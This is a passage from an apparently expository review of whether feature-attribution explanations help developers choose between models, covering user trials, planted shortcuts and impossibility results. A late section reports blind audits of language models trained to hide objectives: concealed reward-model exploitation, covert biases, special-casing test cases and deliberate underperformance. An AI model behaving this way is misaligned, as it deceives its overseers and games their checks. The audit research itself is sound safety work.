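so a word that appears in many explanations counts for more than one that appears in few. The coverage of a set of examples is the total importance of all the words that occur in at least one of their explanations. Submodular pick first takes the example with the highest coverage, then whichever example adds the most new coverage, and continues until it reaches the number that the user is willing to read.

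In the invented case below, every word in an explanation has a score of 1.

| Post | Words in its explanation | Coverage on its own | Coverage added after post 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | |
| 2 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| 3 | Posting, Re | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| 4 | God, church | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A user with time for two posts would get posts 1 and 4. Post 2 adds nothing to post 1, and post 3 adds only "Re". Finding the best set takes too long for large collections, but this step-by-step method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

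A widespread shortcut is likely to appear in a random selection of examples. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the newsgroups training examples, so it has a 77% chance of appearing in at least one of six drawn at random. For a shortcut in 2% of the examples, the chance is only 11%. Submodular pick improves on random selection by using all the explanations to choose which examples to show, but it still gives rare words low importance and may leave them out in favor of more common ones. Ribeiro and colleagues did not resolve how to apply the procedure to images, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

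### Simulated users

The first test used the pairs of random forests with ten planted features, which tied on validation accuracy but not on test accuracy.

The simulated user saw explanations for a few validation examples and marked every planted feature in them as untrustworthy. The program then used the explanations for the whole validation set to count the predictions that would change if the user ignored the marked features. It chose the forest with fewer such predictions.

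Across 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than a "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction flips. Submodular pick with LIME did best, and its advantage over picking examples at random was largest when the user saw only a few. An older method, which explains predictions through a simplified imitation of the whole classifier, was only slightly better than guessing.

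This simulated user identified every planted feature it saw and never flagged a genuine one. The trial therefore shows that the explanations contained enough information to choose between models with tied validation accuracy. It doesn't show whether a person, who wouldn't know which features were planted, could use that information.

### Crowd workers and the newsgroups classifiers

In their first trial with people, Ribeiro and colleagues used their two newsgroups classifiers, the original one with the higher held-out accuracy and the cleaned one that did better on web pages. They recruited workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw six posts with the two classifiers' explanations, of at most six words each, side by side and had to decide which classifier would do better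 in the real world.

The experiment had four conditions, with 100 workers in each. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the posts came from either submodular pick or a random draw. Workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier in all four conditions, but they did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with submodular pick than with a random draw.

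No workers in the trial saw the posts without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues point instead to an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection without noticing its serious problems. That comparison is suggestive, but those participants had a different task.

A bigger limitation is that all the workers judged the same pair of models. Recruiting 100 people per condition gives a precise estimate of how often people choose correctly between these two classifiers, but no estimate of how much the result would vary between pairs. That variation matters because developers will be choosing between other models.

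Another group of workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each read ten posts with explanations and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked. In the second round, five new workers examined each of these ten classifiers, and in the third, five more examined each of the resulting fifty, which produced 250 final classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose on average, and rose more when submodular pick had selected the posts. The workers did not know that the web pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier needed just under 11 minutes of human work.

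With submodular pick, each chain of workers removed an average of 200 words, compared with 157 when the posts were chosen at random. Of the 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. This high agreement suggests the unwanted words were easy to spot.

The word-removal trial is relevant to structural conflicts, where a shortcut raises held-out accuracy. Removing the header words probably lowered the retrained classifiers' held-out accuracy, as it did for the researchers' own cleaned version. A developer who accepted only changes that raised the held-out score might therefore have rejected the workers' improvements.

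### Huskies and wolves

In the best-known of the 2016 trials, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, all correct except those for a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with explanations and answered again.

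| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These changes are unlikely to be due to chance. If seven students stopped trusting the classifier and none started, the probability of a result that one-sided from coin tosses is 1 in 64. If 13 students started mentioning snow and none stopped, the probability is about 1 in 4,000.

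However, the explanations may not be the only reason the students' answers changed. No comparison group looked at the pictures again without explanations, and asking the same question twice could have suggested that the first answer was incomplete. Before seeing any explanation, 17 of the 27 students already distrusted the classifier. The two mistakes gave them a clue that ordinary held-out data might not have contained. If the held-out photographs had also shown every wolf in snow and no husky in snow, the classifier would probably have made neither mistake.

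*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) partly addresses the missing comparison group. It describes three experiments with 1,150 crowd workers in total, including one experiment that used a new classifier biased by husky and wolf photographs. Participants predicted the classifier's decisions. Some received uninformative explanations, to test whether explanations help merely by making people pay more attention. The uninformative explanations made their predictions worse, so the content of an explanation matters, at least for predicting what a classifier will do.

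The husky trial also didn't include a good classifier for comparison. If explanations make people suspicious of every model, they will lower trust in a bad one without helping a developer choose. Explanations improve the choice only if they lower trust in the worse model more than in the better one.

### When the sensible-looking model is the better one

All three of the 2016 trials with people used faults that a lay person can recognise, since it takes no training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism or that snow is not part of a wolf. The researchers also knew in advance which model was bad, because they had trained it on data they knew to be faulty or had made faulty themselves. In the trial that required a choice between models, the better model also had the more sensible-looking explanations.

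A small calculation shows why the last point matters. Let r be the probability that a reader correctly identifies which of two models has the more sensible-looking explanations, and let s be the share of pairs in which that model really is the better one. If the reader always chooses the model that looks more sensible, and r is the same for all pairs, the probability of a correct choice is

rs + (1 − r)(1 − s).

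With r = 0.9 and s = 1, the reader is right 90% of the time. This falls to 66% when s = 0.7. When s = 0.5, the reader is right 50% of the time, no matter how skilled they are. The newsgroups trial in effect fixed s at 1 and measured r, but developers also need to know s.

Evidence from chest X-rays suggests that s is below 1. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital, so a heatmap that highlights the lungs could come from a model that relies on traces the scanner left in that area. In Bensmail's tumour data, few readers could say whether it is more sensible to rely on the gene HMGCS2 or on CCK, so r would be low too.

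Explanations can also be wrong about the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews trials in which researchers deliberately showed people incorrect explanations. In a study by Morrison and colleagues, these explanations made people less accurate at a classification task, particularly non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found the same in a task about architectural styles, and their participants also did worse when they later worked alone. According to the review, these trials measured how well people performed with a model, so the harm may have come from misplaced reliance rather than from misunderstanding the model.

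### Harder pairs of models

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, criticised the 2016 design. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. They argue that when one model clearly matches human expectations and the other clearly doesn't, people can choose correctly without studying the explanations closely. They knew of only one similar trial since 2016, and it too had compared a single pair of models with an obvious difference.

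Their own trial used three models that find the answer to a question in a short passage from Wikipedia. The strong model was a version of BERT trained for the task. The middling model was a smaller version that scored about 20 points lower on an accuracy-like measure. The researchers had trained the weak model to follow the absurd rule of picking the first place in the passage where the question's last word occurs.

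The 48 crowd workers compared the strong model with one of the other two. They saw the ten words that had most influenced each model's answer. Some saw scores based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's representation changes slightly. Others saw integrated gradients, which add up these responses along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

| Pair | Correct choices with gradients | Correct choices with integrated gradients |
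|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak | 89% | 95% |
| Strong and middling | 85% | 52% |

With the obvious pair of models, integrated gradients looked slightly better than plain gradients, although the difference was not significant. With the closer pair, people who used integrated gradients scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. About half of these workers' comments were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. A trial with only the obvious pair would not have revealed this problem.

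González and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients might describe the models more faithfully but confuse lay readers, in which case an engineer could do better with this method. Their trial can't settle this because they recruited no experts.

The explanations did help people understand even the absurd model. In a separate experiment, 123 workers tried to predict which words a model would give as its answer. For the weak model on ordinary passages, they were right 16% of the time without explanations, 58% with integrated gradients and 69% with plain gradients. Part of this gain comes from the fact that the highlighted words often include the answer.

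More recent trials have asked people to choose between image classifiers. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed five pictures to 60 people from a range of academic disciplines. Three networks gave the same label to each picture, so only their explanations differed. Participants had to choose the network they expected to be most accurate on new images. The networks' accuracies on ImageNet were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

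Each participant saw explanations from either LIME, integrated gradients, SHAP or Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses gradients to colour the broad regions of a picture that most support the predicted label. After everyone had taken the test once, one group spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations, and another questioned EMCEE, a chatbot that the researchers had trained to discuss them. Everyone then took the test again.

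| Method | First attempt, all groups | After reading | After talking to EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 52% |
| Grad-CAM | 76–80% | 84% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 20–24% | 24% | 44% |
| SHAP | 44–48% | 48% | 80% |

The individual figures in the last two columns are rough because each cell covers only five people, but the differences between the methods are large. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), an earlier trial with the same three networks and more participants, found nearly the same starting figures: 37–38% for LIME and 81–82% for Grad-CAM. These rose to 53% and 92% after participants had a conversation with a human expert.

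LIME had worked well for crowd workers reading newsgroup posts, but when people without training used it on photographs, their choices were barely better than guessing. With integrated gradients, the choices were worse than guessing, although 75 answers about five pictures are too few to conclude that the method misleads people. The gains from conversation suggest that participants struggled partly because they did not know how to read the explanations.

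These results are also more favourable than a developer should expect. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure whether people understood the explanations, so they picked pictures for which the more accurate networks had the more reasonable ones. This again fixes s at 1 in the calculation above. People achieved the 76–80% for Grad-CAM on such pictures.

In all of these later choice trials, the right answer was the model with the higher accuracy on a standard benchmark. A developer who could see that score would have chosen correctly every time without any explanation. The trials measure whether explanations can substitute for a held-out score that people aren't allowed to see. The newsgroups trial was the only one in which people chose between models when the held-out score was misleading.

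### Judging one model at a time

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to imagine they were quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and an attribution map, and rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median rating for the normal model and two of the faulty ones.

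| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on partly wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several slightly noisy copies of the picture. People clearly rejected the model trained on wrong labels and a model whose top layer the researchers had reset, but in both cases mostly because the predictions were wrong. A developer would catch both faults from held-out accuracy.

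The model that relied on the background is the important case because held-out accuracy may not reveal such a fault. Adebayo and colleagues found by computation that the maps highlighted the background, and most participants noticed that the highlighted area was not the part they expected. Some still recommended the model, and with integrated gradients, its median rating was no lower than the normal model's.

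The results for the other two methods are better than the study's conclusion suggests. The study found that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions", because they did not reject the background model outright. But a developer choosing between two models only needs to see a difference between them, and a median of 4 for one and 2 for the other would usually be enough. Adebayo and colleagues also note that participants may have relied on the labels because they could recognise the dogs, and might behave differently in an unfamiliar field.

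Experts in the relevant field don't necessarily do better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, participants from 13 US states diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as the possible causes. Of the clinicians, 226 saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

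A normal model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 points over their unaided level. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023), systematically biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce that loss. The explanations had shown the fault. In one example from University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a biased model's explanations highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses.

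These clinicians were diagnosing a patient, not judging a model, so they may have given the highlighted areas little thought. A hospital committee comparing two products would have more time and a clearer task. Even so, the trial casts doubt on the husky experiment's assumption that people will stop relying on a model when they see it using irrelevant evidence.

Other trials have found that explanations add little to a prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) found that explanations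 helped people make decisions only marginally and in some cases made their decisions worse.

Explanations of a model's overall behavior may be more useful for choosing between models than explanations of single predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), crowd workers studied a BERT model that detected fake hotel reviews, then edited reviews to make the model less confident. Popular explanations of single predictions did not help them. They succeeded when the researchers trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT and showed them the linear model's overall word weights. The workers were not choosing between models, but the result supports the idea behind submodular pick, that people need an overview of a model and not just a few of its predictions.

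### When the explanation and the score disagree

Developers who use explanations will normally know the held-out scores as well. The crowd workers in the newsgroups trial chose from explained posts without seeing the two models' accuracy figures, as did participants in the later choice trials. The newsgroups trial therefore does not show how many workers would have rejected a model with a 5.4-point lead because the words in its explanations looked wrong.

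How much weight an explanation deserves depends on how reliable each source of evidence is. Suppose the held-out score picks the better of two models with probability a, a reader of explanations does so with probability e, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the reader is right is

e(1 − a) / (e(1 − a) + a(1 − e)).

A reader who disagrees with the score is more likely to be right than wrong only if e is larger than a. González and colleagues found that people using plain gradients chose correctly 85% of the time on their closer pair of models. If e is 85%, a reader who disagrees with the score is right only about 10% of the time for two ImageNet models picked at random and deployed on data like ImageNet-V2, where the earlier estimate of a was 98%. For two wildlife classifiers trained from scratch with nearly equal scores, a was 53%, and the reader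 is right 83% of the time. With integrated gradients, people chose correctly only 52% of the time, so even with the wildlife classifiers the developer would do slightly better to follow the score.

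## Explanations checked against models whose evidence is known

A reader who interprets an explanation correctly can still choose the wrong model if the explanation is wrong about what the model uses. This is hard to check with an ordinary model. Most people ask whether the highlighted area makes sense, and *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how that can go wrong. If a heatmap highlights the object in a picture, people conclude that the network uses the object and that the method works, even though the network may be using something else. If the network uses the object but the heatmap highlights the background, they cannot tell that the heatmap is wrong. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods, one in three of which evaluated the explanations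 anecdotally.

A better check is to build a model whose evidence is known. Researchers plant a feature in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and see whether the explanation highlights it. They also need a model that doesn't use the feature, because an explanation that highlights it for both models doesn't show which one uses it.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They used a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and tied each to a single category. In the hand X-rays, which the models sorted by bone age, only images of children before puberty had the tag.

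To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the model had put in other categories and measured what percentage moved into the shortcut's category. They called a model spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every combination of shortcut and category.

They then compared each attribution map with the ideal map for a spurious model, which highlights only the shortcut. Their similarity measure is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for images containing the tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that passes back only positive contributions.

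| Method | Hands, spurious | Hands, normal | Knees, spurious | Knees, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The normal models' maps resemble the ideal map almost as closely as the spurious models' maps do. The largest gap between the two is 0.21. On the dog photographs it never exceeds 0.07, and with plain gradients the normal model's maps match the tag more closely than the spurious model's. Some of the similarity may come from areas where both the model's map and the ideal map are blank. Even so, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it, and a developer who trusted the maps might reject a sound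 model.

The blurred background was harder to detect. None of the attribution methods reliably showed that a model depended on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other types of explanation. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance. When the researchers tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the attribution methods. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. For a spurious model, more of the top-ranked images contained the shortcut, but a developer would have to know which shortcut to look for and choose a test image that contained it.

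### When the examiner doesn't know what to look for

A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the two models' maps on clean images. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, so the maps differed. But they could not highlight a tag that wasn't there, and a difference between maps isn't evidence of a fault. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart-trace classifiers, the attribution maps of models that differed only in random seed had an average correlation of 0.52. When Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV, the results for the spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable for all the ordinary concepts.

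The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers on the five-point scale from their earlier trial, where 5 is the most favourable. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The researchers split the participants into two groups and told only one about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
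|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The study concludes that no method led uninformed people to reject the spurious model, and that only TCAV led informed people to reject it. As in the earlier trial, the results are somewhat better for someone choosing between two models. Uninformed people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated both the same. But one point on a five-point scale is a weak signal, and many people would still use a model with a median rating of 3.

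*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective" at detecting such shortcuts.

### Making the planted feature necessary

A model can ignore a planted feature if the rest of the input is informative enough. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) identified this problem in earlier tests. Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, is a co-author. In one test, each kind of animal had its own background, and the supposedly correct explanation was the background alone. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those pictures could be highly accurate with only the animal or only the background. They make a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative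 Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which reported that some methods are more likely than others to highlight unimportant features.

Their solution is to change the labels. In a yes/no task, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. Without the planted feature, no model can then have an expected accuracy above

max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the original image is useless for predicting them. The researchers then add a feature, such as a watermark, to every image with a positive label. A model that is right on 95% of new images must be using the watermark.

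Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way on pairs of similar bird species, with a watermark, blur, noise or a change in brightness or hue as the planted feature. About 70 of the networks had a test accuracy above 95%. Nearly all of the attribution for these networks should fall on the altered part of the image. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, which included LIME and Grad-CAM, but on average only 69% of its attribution fell on the altered part. That part covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored 40%.

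SHAP also did better with large, obvious watermarks than with faint ones, although developers most need help with the faint ones. Missing watermarks were another problem. A model that has learned that a watermark means "positive" can classify every image without one as negative, and its evidence is then an empty patch. LIME can hide a watermark to test its effect, but it can't easily add a missing one.

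In a test on text, researchers randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the model must have relied on the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. The model had an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when the network combines them, and some researchers read these weights as an explanation. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

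Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better. In the basic test, nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review were informative, some also selected articles from the other half. The selected words were guaranteed to include the evidence, but they could also include misleading extra words.

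Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real audit. The developer trains a model that has to use a known feature and checks whether the planned explanation method highlights it. This takes an extra training run, and a method that highlights a watermark may still miss a subtler feature.

### Tests against readable models

Some models are simple enough to reveal the correct attribution directly. If a model adds up separate functions of its features,

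F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

then the contribution of each feature is just the value of its function. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compared explanations with such known contributions. They also included models in which some functions combine several features, and matched the explanation's total for those features with the true total.

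Carmichael and Scheirer measured error by the cosine distance, which is 0 if the explanation has all the contributions in the right proportions and 1 if it is unrelated to them. On four real datasets, the error was at most 0.049 for SHAP and between 0.062 and 0.949 for LIME. On 2,000 artificial models, every method became less accurate as the number of features and the interactions between them increased. Carmichael and Scheirer see no reason to expect better explanations of typical neural networks, which have more interactions than these models.

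SHAP scored nearly perfectly in Carmichael and Scheirer's test but did worse on the bird photographs, partly because images have too many pixels for an exact calculation and partly because the two tests define a correct answer differently. SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to an average input, and Carmichael and Scheirer adjusted for that average before comparing. Their test shows that SHAP can calculate this quantity well for simple models, but a developer usually wants to know what the model would do if the feature changed.

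### What an attribution can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods, the gap between these two questions can be as wide as possible. The proof concerns methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions φ for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline:

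Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Two single-feature models show the difficulty. Suppose the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the developer wants an explanation at x = 0.577. With only one feature, completeness makes the feature's attribution equal to the output minus the average output.

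| Model | Output at 0.577 | Average output | Attribution | Output at 0.677 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1 if x is above 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first model, a small change to the feature changes the output even though the feature's attribution is zero, while in the second the same change has no effect and the attribution is large. A developer who took zero to mean "unused" and a large value to mean "used" would be wrong about both models.

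The general proof uses the same idea. The average depends on how the model behaves far from x, so changing the model there can give the feature any attribution without affecting the model's behaviour near x. Two models can therefore behave in any two ways near x, such as one rising and the other falling, and still have the same attribution.

The theorem has three conditions:

- the attribution method is complete and linear;
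- the feature can take a range of values around x, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the developer is asking about;
- the models are flexible enough to behave in one way near x and another way elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are.

Under these conditions, take any rule for deciding from the attribution whether a model uses a feature. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability of a "yes" for any model that does, and its specificity the lowest probability of a "no" for any model that doesn't. Then

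sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "yes" gives 1 + 0. Both add up to 1, so no rule can be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

This result concerns the worst case, so attributions may still work well for the models that training usually produces. It doesn't cover linear models, LIME or plain gradients. A gradient always gives the right answer for small enough changes.

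Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with the effect of changing each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method performed close to random guessing on the three image datasets. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they are weaker evidence about features such as tags, which cover many pixels.

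The alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. This escapes the theorem because the developer observes the model's behaviour near x directly, and its behaviour elsewhere no longer matters. Some uncertainty remains, since a model could respond only to values that the developer didn't try. To rule out very narrow responses, Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. If the developer tries n random values within a distance δ, the test never accuses a model that ignores the feature, and it detects a response of at least ε with a probability of

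1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can vary at once. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. A developer who already suspects the watermark can avoid most of these queries by removing all of it at once.

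### Explanations that contradict each other

Known answers also matter because different methods' explanations of the same prediction often differ. Even LIME alone can give different explanations from one run to the next, since it makes its altered copies at random. Suppose its linear formula is typically off by 0.1 and each word is present in half of the copies. With 100 equally weighted copies, each word's score has a standard error of about 0.02. Words with scores of 0.05 and 0.04 could easily swap ranks in the next run, and one of them might drop out of a short explanation. With 5,000 copies, the standard error falls to about 0.003.

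More copies don't resolve disagreements between methods. Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to a network's prediction that one patient had diabetes. Plain gradients gave the most weight to a measure of family history, while the other three methods emphasised glucose. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, but LIME and integrated gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations couldn't tell from it that the others differed.

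A correct attribution can make a good model look faulty. Suppose one blood test measures the signal of a disease plus some interference, and a second test measures only the interference. The best model subtracts the second result from the first, so it relies heavily on a test that by itself has no connection with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to such variables. A reader who expects every important feature to predict the disease might reject the better model.

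Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately build a discriminatory model whose explanations look harmless.

Explanations based on a network's internal workings can depend heavily on the analyst's choices too. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied circuits, the sets of internal connections that are supposed to produce a particular behaviour. He searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the circuit it uses to work out which person in a sentence is receiving something. He ran the search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published tools, and converted each usable result into a standard statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many connections it involves.

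Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. At equal size, the circuits were more consistent than random sets of connections, so they contained some information. The study covers one small model and one task.

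### Audits of language models with hidden objectives

Blind audits apply the planted-shortcut test to language models. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The three successful teams could use behavioural tests and interpretability tools as well as the data, so the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. It is also weak evidence about how much the data mattered, because only one team lacked it.

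To compare tools more systematically, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was correct.

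The table compares ordinary chat with chat plus one extra tool. In the three most successful setups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the auditor read the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

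The three successful tools don't examine the model's internals. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat, largely because the auditor used them too little or chose poor prompts. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on those with the stronger training. On the hardest group of models, no tool added more than 2.1 points.

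Where an interpretability tool did help, it gave the auditor an idea to test. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. Using ordinary chat, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, it succeeded in 8. The tool revealed features related to AI governance, and the auditor then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. Having the model continue answers with fixed openings worked better still, with 15 successes.

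One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The same tool, the sparse autoencoder, found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor didn't follow up on this clue. It asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The tool for making models more honest often led them to report faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false leads.

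These results may understate what a more capable auditor could do with the same tools. But the behaviours came from narrow extra training, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Since every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none, which a developer comparing two models would also need to know.

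Tests of behaviour also have limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues in which access to a model's inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The held-out score of such a model would be misleading.

### Testing a suspicion

A developer comparing two models can best use an explanation to identify possible problems to test. Suppose that one candidate in ten relies on a hospital tag, and that the maps highlight the tag for 80% of those models and 40% of the others. A highlighted tag then raises the probability that a model relies on it only from 10% to 18%. This increase is too small to justify rejecting the model, but large enough to justify testing whether it relies on the tag.

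Adebayo and colleagues established which models were spurious by adding the tag to images without one, which is such a test. It needs very few images when the dependence is strong. Suppose a developer adds the tag to ten images and concludes that the model relies on it if the model moves at least five of them into the tag's category. With the researchers' thresholds of 85% and 10%, and if the images behave independently, this rule is wrong less than once in 500 times for either kind of model. The developer can run both candidates on the same edited images and compare the results.

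A model might react to an edit just because the patch is unfamiliar, so the developer should also try neutral patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays. Some features can't be cut out, such as the traces of the scanner that Zech and colleagues found in most regions of an X-ray. Testing for these would require images of similar patients from different scanners. If editing isn't possible, the developer can look for real examples in which the suspected feature appears without its usual label, such as photographs with the copyright tag but no horse.

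## Selection rules compared with one another

Testing for a suspected shortcut may eliminate some candidates, but a developer with several left still needs a rule for choosing one. Researchers can compare such rules fairly by training a pool of models once, applying every rule to that pool, and measuring how the chosen models perform on data like those in deployment. The usual measure is regret:

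regret = error of the chosen model − lowest error in the pool.

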